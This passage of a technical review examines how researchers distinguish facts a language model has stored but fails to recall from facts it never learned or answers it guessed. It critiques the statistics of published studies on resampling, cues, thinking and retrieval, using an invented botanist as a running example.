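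| 1% | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| 5% | 0.40 | 0.79 |
| 10% | 0.65 | 0.96 |
| 20% | 0.89 | 0.999 |

A single right answer among many tries is therefore weak evidence that the model has stored the fact. Suppose that in 30 tries, a model gives the right answer at least once 95% of the time if it has stored the fact, and 79% of the time if it can only guess. If storage and guessing seemed equally likely beforehand, getting at least one right answer would raise the probability of storage from 50% to only 55%.

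The figures in the table are on the high side because they assume independent tries, and real tries are rarely independent. A model that guesses from a name will tend to make the same guess under every wording, which makes at least one lucky hit less likely for the same average success rate. But some experiments use far more than 30 tries. With 1,000 samples per question, as in work discussed later, even a 0.1% chance per try would produce at least one lucky hit 63% of the time.

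This objection applies to several published labels. *When to Trust Context* (2025) classifies a fact as "weakly known" if a model gets it right in at least one of 32 samples but in fewer than 30% of them. If a model had an independent 5% chance of guessing right on each sample, the fact would be classified as weakly known about 81% of the time.

Faghih and colleagues similarly treat one right answer among the paraphrases as a sign of latent knowledge. They estimate that in some cases a model could answer a further 30% of questions this way. Paraphrases that change the question could inflate that estimate. Human annotators agreed that the paraphrases kept the meaning in 92% to 98% of the pairs they checked. If 5% of paraphrases changed the question, a set of ten would have about a 40% chance of containing at least one.

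The same researchers then had models write their own paraphrases before answering. On a subset of SimpleQA, this raised the number of right answers for six of seven models. But GPT-3.5 Turbo attempted 80% of the questions instead of 49% and gained only about one right answer for every ten extra attempts, so much of its gain could come from extra guessing. GPT-4.1 is a better example of recovered knowledge, because it attempted 2.6% more of the questions and got 2.4% more of them right.

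Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026), in *From Architecture to Output*, gave three models one more try at 111 obscure questions they had got wrong. The new prompt asked for the correct answer in one clear sentence, and the models got only two right. The researchers plausibly conclude that these errors came from missing knowledge. Yet if each attempt had the same independent 1.8% chance of success, 30 attempts would produce at least one correct answer to about 42% of the questions, and those errors would then be classified as semantic illusions.

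### Success rates above a baseline

The obvious reply is to count how often the right answer appears and compare that rate with what guessing would produce. Multiple-choice questions provide a rough baseline. In one test in *CLADE* (2026), Qwen2.5-0.5B had to pick the disease linked to a drug from five options. On facts that the drug's Wikipedia article didn't mention, it was right 25.1% of the time. Since chance alone would give 20%, the estimated share of facts the model knew is

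(0.251 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20) ≈ 6%

So the model got about a quarter of these questions right but had probably learned only about one fact in sixteen. This correction assumes that the model guesses evenly among the options. If it picks common diseases more often, and the right answers tend to be common diseases, the true share could be lower.

*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* uses the same reasoning to calculate how well any signal from a model's own output could identify its right answers. Suppose a model gets 60% of four-option questions right. By the formula above, it knows about 47% of the answers and guesses another 13% correctly. No signal can distinguish the correct guesses from the wrong ones, so even a perfect detector of knowledge would score only about 0.89 on the scale where 1 is perfect.

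A stricter rule is to require the right answer every time. A model guessing at random among five options has about a one in ten million chance of being right ten times out of ten, according to *Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks with Consistency Evaluation* (2025). But the rule works only if the model guesses independently each time.

Changing the order of the answer options helps break up repeated guesses. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for shared patterns in the errors of 24 models. Beyond differences in overall skill, the largest pattern was a preference for certain answer letters, mainly from one small model, Llama 3.2 1B. When Ali rotated the options, the preference stayed with the letter. Counting a question as correct only if the model got it right in every rotation removed the part of the pattern that came from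 guesses. Rotation works because it changes what the guess depends on without changing the fact being tested. Rewording Korvander's question doesn't do this, because every version still contains her Dutch-sounding name.

The published success rates allow a partial test of whether guessing explains the semantic illusions that Kim and colleagues found. For the median illusion, Gemma answered 17% of the 30 paraphrases correctly and Llama 13%, or about five and four paraphrases. A model guessing with a 5% chance of success would average 1.5 correct answers per question. But only questions with at least one correct answer count as semantic illusions, and among those its median would be two. The published medians are about two to two and a half times as high, so guessing at 5% doesn't explain the typical case.

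Guessing correctly 13% to 17% of the time would explain it, and that rate isn't unusual when a question has only a few plausible answers. For the half of the semantic illusions with success rates at or below the median, guessing at lower rates fits better.

A model with a 5% chance of guessing the right answer to any question would also keep producing new semantic illusions with more tries, from 40% of its errors after ten to 79% after 30. Kim and colleagues found that the rate at which confabulations became semantic illusions levelled off between 18% and 24%. This counts against a single guessing rate for all questions, but not against guessing in general, because if some questions were easier to guess than others, the easy ones would change label within the first few tries and the rest might never change.

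Their labels predict which errors are easier to repair. Methods that use signs of uncertainty to revise an answer corrected about 30% of the semantic illusions they detected and about 4% of the confabulations. The methods used only the original question, so they could not reuse the successful paraphrases. However, semantic illusions should be easier to correct even if some are guesses, because by definition another try can succeed on them. The researchers did not measure a guessing baseline for each question, so we can't tell how much of the 0.62 comes from stored facts and how much from lucky guesses.

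The earlier test with 40 invented women could supply such a baseline. Suppose the researcher asks about each of them in 30 wordings, and "Turku" appears once in the 1,200 answers. A model guessing at that rate would say "Turku" at least once in 30 questions about Korvander only about 2.5% of the time, so even one such answer would be fairly good evidence that the model stored her birthplace. But if she had come from Amsterdam, and the model gave that answer for 70% of the invented women, 20 right answers out of 30 would be no evidence that it knew this.

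### Known facts that a new prompt loses

*HACK* also tests consistency in the opposite direction, starting with facts that a model gets right six times out of six and checking whether a different prompt makes it fail. Requiring six correct answers largely excludes one-off lucky guesses, though not guesses that the model repeats. Simhi and colleagues tried four kinds of prompt, each with ten versions. The table gives the range across the three models.

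| Prompt | Known facts lost, TriviaQA | Known facts lost, Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic requests, such as a carefully written instruction to be accurate | 3.7–5.2% | 7.1–10.6% |
| A short instruction to be truthful | 4.0–5.3% | 8.2–11.9% |
| A persona, such as a hesitant user | 4.1–5.9% | 9.0–12.6% |
| A story about a weak student who only needs to pass, with deliberate typos | 4.2–6.4% | 9.0–13.9% |

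A request for truthful answers lowered the number of correct answers almost as much as the story about the weak student did. This suggests that much of the drop comes from changing the prompt, regardless of the instruction. The new prompts also contained one sample question instead of the original test's three, which could itself explain some of the drop.

The wrong answers in the published examples are closely related to the right ones. When instructed to be truthful, Llama 3.1 8B changed its answer for Greenland's national animal from the polar bear to the Arctic fox, and Mistral 7B changed the location of the Java Trench from the Indian Ocean to the Pacific. Such errors could come from interference by related facts, or from a prompt that weakens the signal for the right answer so that the model gives a plausible guess instead, as in the experiment by Kukreja and colleagues. The study established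 that the models could give the right answer, but it did not test whether removing a competing fact would restore that answer. Edits to the models' internal states did repair more of these errors than of errors on unknown facts (discussed below).

Between 9% and 43% of the errors on known facts were confident, depending on the model, the dataset and the measure of confidence. The researchers measured confidence by the probability of the answer's first token, by that token's lead over the next most likely one, and by semantic entropy. For each measure, they chose the threshold that best separated errors from right answers, and counted the errors on the confident side of it. These percentages are averages that come from a wider set of 56 realistic prompts and include versions of the models trained to follow instructions.

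Confident errors also recurred across prompts more often than other errors. Overlap was measured as the number of facts in both sets divided by the number in either. For Llama 3.1 8B on Natural Questions, with confidence measured by token probability, confident errors under different groups of prompts overlapped by 26%, compared with 5% for random sets of errors of the same size. Random noise is therefore a poor explanation for the confident errors, and a strong competing association that repeatedly overrides the correct one is a better explanation. However, the prompts may also share some feature that leads the model to the same mistake.

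### The same error in another model

Comparing answers from other models can help narrow down the cause. If several unrelated models all give Amsterdam as Korvander's birthplace, the explanation could be a common false source, a guess from her name or confusion with the same famous painter, but not a quirk of one model's weights. If the other models answer Turku, her birthplace was probably in widely available text, so the first model is more likely to have been trained on it, though it may still not have stored it.

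The recall failures in *HACK* differed greatly between models. On facts that both models in a pair knew, Simhi and colleagues found that the overlap between their errors ranged from 0.09 to 0.16. For a single model under two kinds of prompt, it ranged from 0.29 to 0.47. (The paper describes the denominator for pairs of models as all the facts they know. But each model erred on less than 7% of its known TriviaQA facts, so an overlap of 0.09 or more must be a share of the errors.)

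If two models each lost 5% of their shared facts at random, their errors would overlap by about 0.03, and at 12% by about 0.06. The observed overlap is higher, so the models share some weaknesses. Most failures still occur in only one of the two models, which fits the idea that recall depends on how each model's weights happen to arrange its facts. The comparison covers only which facts the models got wrong, not whether they gave the same wrong answer.

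Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. But Llama may have answered many of the others correctly, so this figure doesn't show how often the two models agree when both are wrong.

Multiple-choice tests show much more agreement. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that two related Llama models chose the same wrong option on 97% of the questions that both got wrong, compared with a third expected by chance. Agreement was generally higher between more accurate models.

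Shared false beliefs could explain this, but so could the test format. Multiple-choice questions offer only a few wrong answers, and one is often more tempting than the rest. Models may also favour the same answer letters. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) allows for this by shuffling the wrong answers while keeping each model's preferences among the options. GPT-4.1 and Claude models did appear to share some confident errors, but one comparison included only 12 questions that both models got wrong, and its result was not statistically significant.

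Lucky guesses are also a problem when researchers pool many models. In the Colombian test, at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, and the paper concludes that the models collectively know the answers. If each question had four options, at least one of 15 independent random guessers would be right on 98.7% of questions.

Overlap between two models' errors can also be misleading when both models get nearly every question wrong. Sadi and colleagues compared Pythia and Mamba, two 2.8-billion-parameter models with different architectures but the same training data. Each got only three of 200 SimpleQA questions right, and both made factual errors on 182 of the same questions. Pythia made 187 factual errors and Mamba made 195, so chance alone would give an overlap of about 182.

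## Cues that help recall without giving the answer

Besides resampling answers and rewording questions, researchers can give the model a cue. Suppose a model answers "Amsterdam" when asked where Korvander was born, but "Turku" when the same question follows a paragraph about her childhood. If the paragraph neither names Turku nor hints at it, the information must have come from the model's weights.

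That argument has two weak points. First, a cue may reveal more than it seems to. If a paragraph mentions the Finnish coast, only a few sizeable towns remain, and a model that never stored her birthplace could guess the right one. Second, the model may have stored related facts, such as where Finnish botanists of her time usually studied, and could infer Turku from them. A test with cues therefore needs an estimate of how much each cue would help a model that had never stored the fact.

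The cues that researchers have tried range from a passage that leaves out the answer to a list that includes it.

| Cue | What it adds from outside | How it could help a model that lacks the fact |
|---|---|---|
| The passage that states the fact, cut off before the answer | Surrounding details | The model infers the answer from the details |
| Time to think | Nothing | The model works out a better guess from other stored facts |
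| The first token of the answer | A word or part of a word | The model picks a likely answer that starts that way |
| A list of options | The answer, among wrong ones | The model rules out the others |

### Two thousand facts from Wikipedia

The largest test of this kind is WikiProfile, a benchmark that Calderon and colleagues built from Wikipedia. It has 2,150 facts with ten questions each. One fact is that bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of the band Friends Again.

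Two questions test whether the model has encoded the fact. The first gives the Wikipedia text up to the point where Paterson's name would appear, typically about 100 words, and the model continues it. The second gives the same passage but ends by asking for the bassist's name, because a chat model might continue the sentence in some other reasonable way. Four more questions omit the passage. Two are direct and ask for the bassist, one in wording close to the source and one in conversational wording. The other two are reverse questions that ask for the band. The last four questions are multiple-choice versions of those four.

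Thirteen models answered every question eight times with thinking (writing out some reasoning before the answer) and eight times without, which produced about 4.5 million responses. A model passed a question if more than half of its gradable responses were right. A fact counted as encoded if the model passed at least one of the two passage tasks without thinking, and as known if the model passed all four direct and reverse questions.

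| Model | Encoded, known without thinking | Encoded, known only with thinking | Encoded, not known | Not encoded, not known | Not encoded, known with thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2% | 14.9% | 10.9% | 1.6% | 0.3% |
| GPT-5 | 61.6% | 21.5% | 12.2% | 4.0% | 0.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.7% | 10.3% | 19.6% | 4.1% | 0.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 43.5% | 20.3% | 19.0% | 14.0% | 3.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 36.2% | 8.6% | 31.6% | 23.1% | 0.5% |
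| Gemma 3 1B | 0.9% | 0.5% | 13.0% | 85.2% | 0.5% |

GPT-5 encoded 95% of the facts and Gemini 3 Pro 98%. GPT-5 had encoded but could not directly recall 34% of the facts, and Gemini 3 Pro 26%. With thinking, GPT-5 still failed on 12% and Gemini 3 Pro on 11%. In the Gemma 3 family, as model size rose from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters, encoding failures fell from 85% to 23%, while recall failures rose from 13% to 32%.

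Rare facts lagged further behind popular ones in recall than in encoding. GPT-5 encoded 91% of the facts from the least-viewed fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 98% of those from the most-viewed fifth. Among the facts it had encoded, it directly recalled 53% of the rare ones and 78% of the popular ones. On these figures, a strong model that gets an obscure botanist's birthplace wrong has more likely failed to recall it than failed to store it, provided Wikipedia has an article about her.

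### How much of the gap comes from the scoring

A fact counts as encoded if the model passes at least one of two questions, but as known only if it passes all four of another set. That difference alone causes some facts to be classified as recall failures. Suppose all six questions were equally hard and a model had an independent 85% chance of passing each one. It would count as encoding 98% of the facts but knowing only 52%, a gap of 46 points, even if the passage had not helped.

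The same arithmetic can widen the gap between rare and popular facts. If a model passed 94% of questions about popular facts and 85% of those about rare ones, it would recall 78% of the popular facts and 52% of the rare ones, close to GPT-5's real figures. Its encoding rates would be 99.6% and 97.8%. A nine-point difference in difficulty would look like a small problem with storage and a large one with recall. In practice, a model's answers to questions about the same fact tend to be right or wrong together, which weakens this effect, so the scoring probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

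Calderon and colleagues checked several of their choices. When they raised the pass mark from 50% to 99%, so that every gradable response had to be right, the strongest models still encoded nearly all the facts, and thinking still recovered more than 10% of facts. Resampling the responses showed that eight per question were enough to estimate the share of passed questions to within half a percentage point. Changing how partly correct answers were treated made little difference. These checks varied how well a model must do on each question, but kept the "one of two" and "all four" rules.

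A breakdown of the failures shows the effect of those rules more clearly. Of the encoded facts that GPT-5 did not know without thinking, it failed only the reverse questions for 52%, only the direct questions for 23%, and both for the rest. The passage tasks test only the direct direction, so the direct questions are the fairer comparison. Without thinking, GPT-5 failed at least one direct question for 17% of the facts it had encoded, and Gemini 3 Pro for 13%. With thinking, both rates fell to about 5%. Recall failures still appear in this comparison, but they are about half as common as the headline figures suggest.

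The passage may also let a model infer a fact it never stored. The researchers tried to prevent this by having a language model select facts that a reader couldn't guess from the passage, and by turning thinking off for these tasks. Gemma 3 1B passed at least one of the tasks for only 14% of the facts. This gives a rough upper limit on how often a model of that size can answer from the passage alone, though a larger model would be better at inference. A model that needs the passage to infer a fact will usually fail without it, and the fact will then count as a recall failure. If GPT-5 had inferred 5% of the facts, they could account for 5 of the 12 percentage points of recall failure that remained with thinking. Running the same tasks on passages about invented people, or about events after a model's training ended, would directly measure how often it infers the answer.

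Faulty questions would also inflate the number of recall failures, but they seem to be rare. The researchers reviewed 237 facts for which the four strongest models they checked all failed the same question, and removed 43. They found three errors in a further sample of 50 facts that three of the four models got wrong.

Stored facts are also easier to find when they come from Wikipedia, because developers tend to prioritise it in training data and the passage tasks use its text almost word for word. The web-search check described in the first section probably also removed some poorly documented facts. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not apply to other sources. If Korvander appears only in a local parish history, the 95% to 98% figures are little help in judging whether a model has stored her birthplace.

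### Time to think

In the models trained to think before answering, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had encoded but did not directly know. Calderon and colleagues report 5% to 15% for facts the models had not encoded, although the shares in the table imply about 19% for GPT-5 mini. Models that were only prompted to reason step by step gained less. Based on the same table, GPT-4.1 recovered about a third of its encoded but not directly known facts, and Gemma 3 27B recovered about a fifth.

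Thinking helped most where direct recall was weakest. It raised GPT-5's recall of encoded facts by 26 points for rare facts and 16 for popular ones, and by 19 points for reverse questions and 12 for direct ones.

The researchers considered three explanations for why thinking helps. It might make answers more varied, so that one of them is more likely to be right, let the model derive the answer from other facts, or help it reach a fact it has stored. They ruled out the first for models trained to think, because those models answered correctly more consistently with thinking than without. They favour the third because each fact needs only one step, and because thinking helped much more with encoded facts than with others.

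That last contrast is weaker evidence than it looks. Three quarters of GPT-5's failures on encoded facts were in one direction only, so thinking often had to correct just one or two of the four answers. For a fact it had not encoded, the model would probably have given more wrong answers, and thinking would have had to correct them all. Gemini 3 Pro also left only about 40 facts unencoded, too few for a precise rate. GPT-5 mini gives a better comparison because it left about 360 facts unencoded. Thinking recovered 52% of its encoded facts and 19% of its unencoded ones.

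Ordinary thinking gives a model both extra computation and hints that it writes for itself. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) separated the two in Gemini 2.5 Flash by replacing the model's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. This filler contains no information about any answer, yet compared with no thinking, it raised accuracy from 20.6% to 26.2% on SimpleQA and from 45.7% to 55.4% on simple questions about entities. A single "Let me think." helped less than repeating it, so the gain did not come only from switching the model into its thinking mode. On SimpleQA, accuracy improved with more filler up to about 2,000 tokens and then declined.

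The filler tokens give the model more computation before it answers. They can't narrow the options, so the information that improved the answers was already in the weights. It may have been the fact itself or related facts that supported a better guess.

Filler never helped as much as real thinking, so the researchers also tested the content of the thinking. They extracted the facts that the model had mentioned while reasoning, removed any that only restated the question or explicitly linked an answer to it, and gave the rest to the model with thinking switched off. This short list recovered most of the benefit of thinking, measured by whether any of up to 100 samples was right. In the two-fact memory, a list of facts about Korvander's botanical work would act like the rewording that mentioned botany. It would bring the question closer to her key and further from the painter's. The list might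 also help more simply, because the filter kept facts that named the answer without linking it to the question. Lucky guesses may also have contributed, since a single right sample was enough.

Cues that the model writes itself can also mislead it. Gekhman and colleagues checked the facts in models' reasoning against web search and found that reasoning with invented facts was substantially more likely to end in a wrong answer. For example, if the model invents the detail that Korvander grew up by the canals, it will be more likely to answer "Amsterdam".

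### The first token of the answer

The beginning of the answer is a much stronger cue. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) started a model's reply with the first token of the correct answer and let the model finish it. For Korvander, the reply might start with "Tur", and the model would have to supply "ku".

The experiment covered 16 open models, from 270 million to 72 billion parameters, and about 12,000 questions in English. Every answer had at least two tokens, so the cue was never the whole answer. Depending on the model, the cue corrected 22% to 49% of the errors. It also turned right answers into wrong ones, from 4% of right answers in Llama 3.1 70B to 37% in the smallest model. Except in the smallest few models, the proportion of errors corrected hardly changed with size.

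Other openings did not help. A random token lowered accuracy by 23 points on average. In two Llama models, a plausible but wrong first token lowered it by 7 to 15 points. In the smaller of the two, the opening "Given the question, my answer is:" changed it by less than one point. These controls show that the content of the cue matters, but not that the models had stored the answers, because a model that only guessed would also do better with the right first letters and worse with the wrong ones.

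Giving a model the first token of an answer can reveal more than a multiple-choice list, depending on how many plausible answers start with that token. Suppose a model assigns equal probability to a thousand towns. A list of four options would raise its chance of guessing right to 25%, and a token shared by ten towns would raise it to 10%. But if only Turku and Turin start with "Tur", that token would raise the chance to 50%, and a model that has learned that Korvander was Finnish could pick Turku without any memory of her birthplace.

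Sok and colleagues tried to measure this in the two Llama models. As a benchmark, they let each model complete every first token it considered likely and counted a question as correct if any completion was right. They then looked at questions for which the correct start was not among those likely tokens. On these, the cue beat the benchmark by about 8 points when only one answer in the dataset had that start, by 10 to 16 points when 2 to 20 answers shared it, and by only 1 or 2 points when more than 20 did. If the cue worked mainly by giving the answer away, unique starts should have helped most. However, a shared start can still give the answer away, because the question also narrows the options. For example, twenty answers in a dataset may begin with "San", but perhaps only one of them is a capital in Central America.

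A second experiment compared right and wrong starts more carefully. The researchers paired questions with the same type of answer, such as two that asked for places, and tested each question with the first token of its own answer and with the first token of its partner's answer. For example, a question about the host of the 1900 Olympics might get "P" for Paris and "L" for London. They focused on pairs in which the two starts had similar initial probabilities, again using only questions for which the correct start had not been among the model's candidates.

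Both the correct and the wrong start usually changed the answer, but the four models tested completed the correct start more confidently for 60% to 67% of questions, where chance would give 50%. This is good evidence that the models had stored something relevant to at least some of the answers. If a model always favoured the correct start for facts it had stored, and otherwise favoured either start at random, these figures would mean it had stored facts for only 20% to 33% of the questions. The true share could be higher, because a model might not always favour the correct start when it has stored a fact only weakly. It could also be lower, because the correct start may simply suit the question better. For example, the pairs were matched on broad types such as "places", which covers both cities and rivers, though the preference shrank only slightly when the researchers matched one model's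 pairs on finer types.

Sok and colleagues also found that the cue and thinking tended to correct the same errors. In Llama 3.1 8B, the cue corrected 60% of the errors that step-by-step reasoning solved at least once in 16 attempts, and 27% of the rest. They treat one such success as a sign that the model had encoded the fact, and attribute this criterion to the WikiProfile study. WikiProfile's test of encoding is stricter, since it excludes thinking and requires more than half of eight responses to be right. A single success in 16 attempts could also be a lucky guess. Giving the first token would also help with questions that are easy to guess, so the overlap could partly reflect how easy the questions are to guess.

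In the two-fact memory, starting the reply with "Tur" rules out Amsterdam, so Turku competes only with other answers that begin the same way, such as Turin. Turku scores 1 if Korvander's fact is stored, but if the fact is missing, Turku and Turin both score 0. The cue can therefore help to tell a stored fact from a missing one. It doesn't show why Amsterdam was leading, because it rules out Amsterdam whatever the reason.

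Finding the right start without help is much harder. When Llama 3.1 8B tried 36 possible first characters and kept the completion it scored highest, its accuracy was barely better than with an ordinary search for the most likely answer. The model typically completed the correct start more confidently than most of the alternatives, but less confidently than its own wrong start. The wrong start competes with the correct one, but the experiment doesn't show where it comes from.

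### Recognising an answer and reversing a question

Recognition, which means picking the right answer from a list, is usually easier than recall. Calderon and colleagues used recognition to study the reversal curse, which Berglund and colleagues documented in 2024. A model showing the reversal curse can answer a direct question but fails the reverse one, as in the earlier Oasis example.

GPT-5 passed both direct questions for 83% of the facts it had encoded and both reverse questions for 74%. When it could choose from four options, it did better on reverse questions (91%) than on direct ones (86%). With options, nine of the 13 models did better on reverse questions than on direct ones, and the other four did about equally well on both. The right answer appeared under each letter twice in the eight attempts, so a model could not pass by always choosing the same letter. The advantage for direct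 questions in free answers also held when the researchers included facts the models had not encoded, and when they compared only answers of the same type, such as people or places.

They conclude that the models had learned the association in both directions, and that the reversal curse is a problem of recall. The success with options has a simpler explanation. When "Love and Money" is in the list, the model can recall that Paterson is that band's bassist and choose the band. This uses only the link from band to bassist, which the passage tasks had already tested, so it doesn't show that the weights hold a separate link from Paterson back to the band. Some lists may also be easy for other reasons. In the published example, the reverse question mentions three former members of Friends Again, and Friends Again is one of the wrong options.

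The same forward lookup could explain why thinking nearly closed the gap between the two directions, from 9 points to 2 for GPT-5. Gekhman and colleagues observed that models reasoning about factual questions tend to list candidate answers. A model that lists several Scottish bands can then check the members of each one, as it could with the options in a multiple-choice question.

A model may also use different weights to recognise an answer than to recall it freely. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) reports that models store pretrained facts in task-specific ways across a range of question formats. If so, a model could have the stored trace it needs to recognise an answer but lack the one it needs for free recall.

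Comparisons between whole benchmarks are even weaker evidence. *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) reports that after fine-tuning on a specialist domain, a model's exact-match score on TriviaQA fell from 65% to 44%, while its scores on two multiple-choice benchmarks stayed level or rose slightly. The model may have kept the facts but become worse at recalling them. But the benchmarks test different facts, so fine-tuning could instead have erased trivia and spared the academic and medical knowledge that the multiple-choice questions test.

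### Changing the competitor and keeping the cue

A successful cue doesn't establish that interference caused the error. Suppose a linear memory holds a single fact, with the band Love and Money as the key and Paterson as the value. The reverse question, which supplies Paterson and asks for the band, will usually return almost nothing, even though there is no other fact to interfere. Listing the band among the options would fix this error, just as it would fix one caused by interference from another fact.

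The studies above changed the cue but not the competing facts. To test for interference, a researcher would keep the question and cue fixed and vary the competitor's strength. The table shows this test for the botanist and the painter, using the earlier overlaps and a strength of 1 for Korvander's own fact. The cue is the rewording that mentions botany.

| Strength of the painter's fact | Plain question: Turku / Amsterdam | With the cue: Turku / Amsterdam |
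|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 / 0 | 0.95 / 0 |
| 2 | 1 / 0.8 | 0.95 / 0.5 |
| 3 | 1 / 1.2 | 0.95 / 0.75 |
| 4 | 1 / 1.6 | 0.95 / 1 |

If the fact about the painter is interfering, the model recalls Turku without the cue when that fact is weak, only with the cue when it is stronger, and not even with the cue when it is stronger still. If the model fails because the question reverses the direction in which it learned Korvander's birthplace, the strength of the painter's fact should make no difference. If the model never stored Korvander's birthplace, weakening the painter's fact may change the wrong answer but won't make the model answer Turku more often than it would by guessing.

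Small models trained on invented biographies would suit this experiment. The models would differ only in how often the painter's biography appears in their training data, and biographies of people whose names look nothing like Korvander's would fill the remaining space. Each model would then answer both the plain question and the cued one.

The researcher could use the invented place names from the fine-tuning study to test a larger pretrained model. One copy of the model would learn names that resemble real cities, such as Bergadena, and another would learn the same number of random identifiers. Both would then answer questions about real cities, first without a cue and then with the first token of the country's name. If the first copy did worse than the second without the cue but as well with it, the similar names probably made the old facts harder to recall without erasing them. Testing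 both copies on invented cities that neither had seen would show how many of the recovered answers the first token alone could produce.

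## Retrieved documents

A document that states the answer is the strongest cue. If a search puts Korvander's biography into the prompt and the model's answer changes from "Amsterdam" to "Turku", the change does not by itself show that the model had never stored her birthplace.

The correction doesn't support that conclusion, because the model can copy the answer from the document whether or not its weights hold the fact. Suppose the biography adds 2 to Turku's score in the two-fact memory. Turku then beats Amsterdam 3 to 1.2 if the weights hold her birthplace, and 2 to 1.2 if they don't. Amsterdam loses in the same way if it was a guess from her name, also with a score of 1.2.

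### Rare facts and common ones

The best-known evidence for retrieval comes from *When Not to Trust Language Models* (Mallen, Asai and colleagues, 2022), which introduced PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions built from the public database Wikidata, and tested ten models on it. The paper measured each subject's popularity by its Wikipedia page views. The strongest model, a version of GPT-3, correctly answered 19% of the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects. The much smaller GPT-Neo 2.7B did better on the same questions when given one retrieved paragraph. On popular subjects, retrieval sometimes made the large models less accurate because the paragraph was misleading. Searching only when the subject was obscure improved accuracy by up to 10% and halved the cost of running GPT-3.

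Answering correctly without documents is no longer a good measure of what a strong model has memorised, although the paper treats it as one. GPT-5 had encoded 91% of the rarest facts in WikiProfile but directly recalled only about half of those, so a document about a rare subject will often correct a recall failure. Popularity is also a crude guide to what a model can recall. *Retrieval Helps or Hurts?* (2024) reports that models can retain popular kinds of fact about less common entities, and struggle most when the combination of entity and relation is rare.

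Newer results show the same split between questions a model can and can't answer alone. In *Understanding Parametric Knowledge Injection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), retrieved text raised the PopQA score of Llama 3.2 1B from 11% to 49%. *PAIRS* (2025) describes a system that first checks whether a model can answer without a search. On the questions that passed this check, adding documents raised the average score across six datasets only from 50.5% to 53.5%. That small net gain could mean that the documents corrected many answers and spoiled nearly as many.

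### Four passages instead of one

A more informative test compares four passages of equal length. The first is about Korvander but leaves out her birthplace, and the second states it. The third is about the painter but leaves out Amsterdam, and the fourth is irrelevant. The researcher tries each passage on questions the model gets wrong without any passage, and on some it gets right.

| Passage | Interference | Absent storage | Learned guessing |
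|---|---|---|---|
| About Korvander, without her birthplace | Turku appears more often than with the irrelevant passage | Turku appears only if the details give it away | The guess follows the details, perhaps to Helsinki |
| About Korvander, with her birthplace | Turku | Turku | Turku |
| About the painter, without Amsterdam | Amsterdam gains, and the model loses some right answers about people with famous near-namesakes | Amsterdam may gain, but the model has no right answer to lose | Amsterdam gains if the passage suggests a Dutch setting |
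| Irrelevant | Only the general effect of added text | Only the general effect of added text | Only the general effect of added text |

The most useful questions for testing the painter's passage are those the model answers correctly without it. Suppose the painter's fact has a strength of 2, so that Turku wins the plain question by 1 to 0.8. If the passage raises the question's overlap with the painter's key from 0.4 to 0.6 and lowers its overlap with Korvander's from 1 to 0.9, Amsterdam wins by 1.2 to 0.9. The model now answers wrongly, although its answer to the plain question showed that it stores the right fact. A passage about another Dutch painter with a very different name would show how much of this effect comes from the Dutch setting.

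The first passage tests whether the model has stored the fact, and the third tests whether the neighbour influences its answer. Any kind of recall failure could produce a gain from the first passage alone, so evidence for interference requires both effects.

A passage may still give away the answer even without the word "Turku". *The Distracting Effect* (Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues, 2025) describes a search that subtracts the answer's vector from the question's, so that it favours passages related to the question but not to the answer. It also describes a filter that rejects any passage that implies the answer. Other documents can also bring the answer back. *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models* (2026) studies models that keep their facts in an external database. In the audit, a fact is deleted and the model is then tested on it with retrieval on and off. A right answer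 with retrieval off suggests that the weights still hold the fact, while a right answer only with retrieval on suggests that other entries helped to supply it.

The irrelevant passage also has to be chosen carefully, because almost any added text can change recall. As the first section described, a sentence about computers lowered a model's score for "Berlin", while *MUDDLE* (2026) cites earlier work in which some off-topic documents improved answers. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026) reports an experiment that copied internal states from one prompt into another. In Pythia-410M, a state from a prompt about the same fact produced the right answer 96.3% of the time, and a state from a prompt about a different fact did so 95.1% of the time. In somewhat later layers, the copied state helped only if its prompt had mentioned an entity. A passage about Korvander might therefore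 help only because it is about a person, so a passage about an unrelated person is a better control than one about a topic such as bridge building.

A passage without the answer can also make a model less likely to use what it has stored. Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Interplay between Parametric and Contextual Knowledge for Large Language Models*, wrote questions that required one fact from a passage and one already stored in the model. On questions about artificial species, five of six models chose "unknown" more often with the passage than without it. For Llama 3.1 70B, the share of "unknown" answers rose from 24% to 63%. It fell back to 24% with instructions that the passage was insufficient and that the model should use its own knowledge. All four passages should therefore come with the same instruction allowing answers from memory.

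### When added knowledge doesn't help

Kim and colleagues sorted errors by whether rewording could fix them, then used those errors to compare methods that add outside knowledge with methods that don't. They ran 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations on the two models from their rewording tests. For each type of error, they measured how often each method corrected the errors it detected.

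The three methods classed as using external knowledge corrected about 20% of the confabulations, the errors that persisted under every rewording. Methods that intervene while the model generates its answer, or check the answer afterwards, corrected almost none. The external-knowledge methods did better on semantic illusions, which rewording could also fix. They detected all types of error at similar rates, so they often supplied knowledge that the model may not have needed.

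If confabulations come from missing facts, a 20% correction rate looks low. Kim and colleagues suggest that the added knowledge often didn't include the missing fact, but they didn't measure how often it did. The correction rate depends on how often the added text contains the fact and how often the model then uses it. If models use the fact 95% of the time, a rate of 20% means that about 21% of the texts contained it. If half the texts contained it, the models used it only 40% of the time. The first case calls for a better search, while the second would mean that models often fail to use a correct document.

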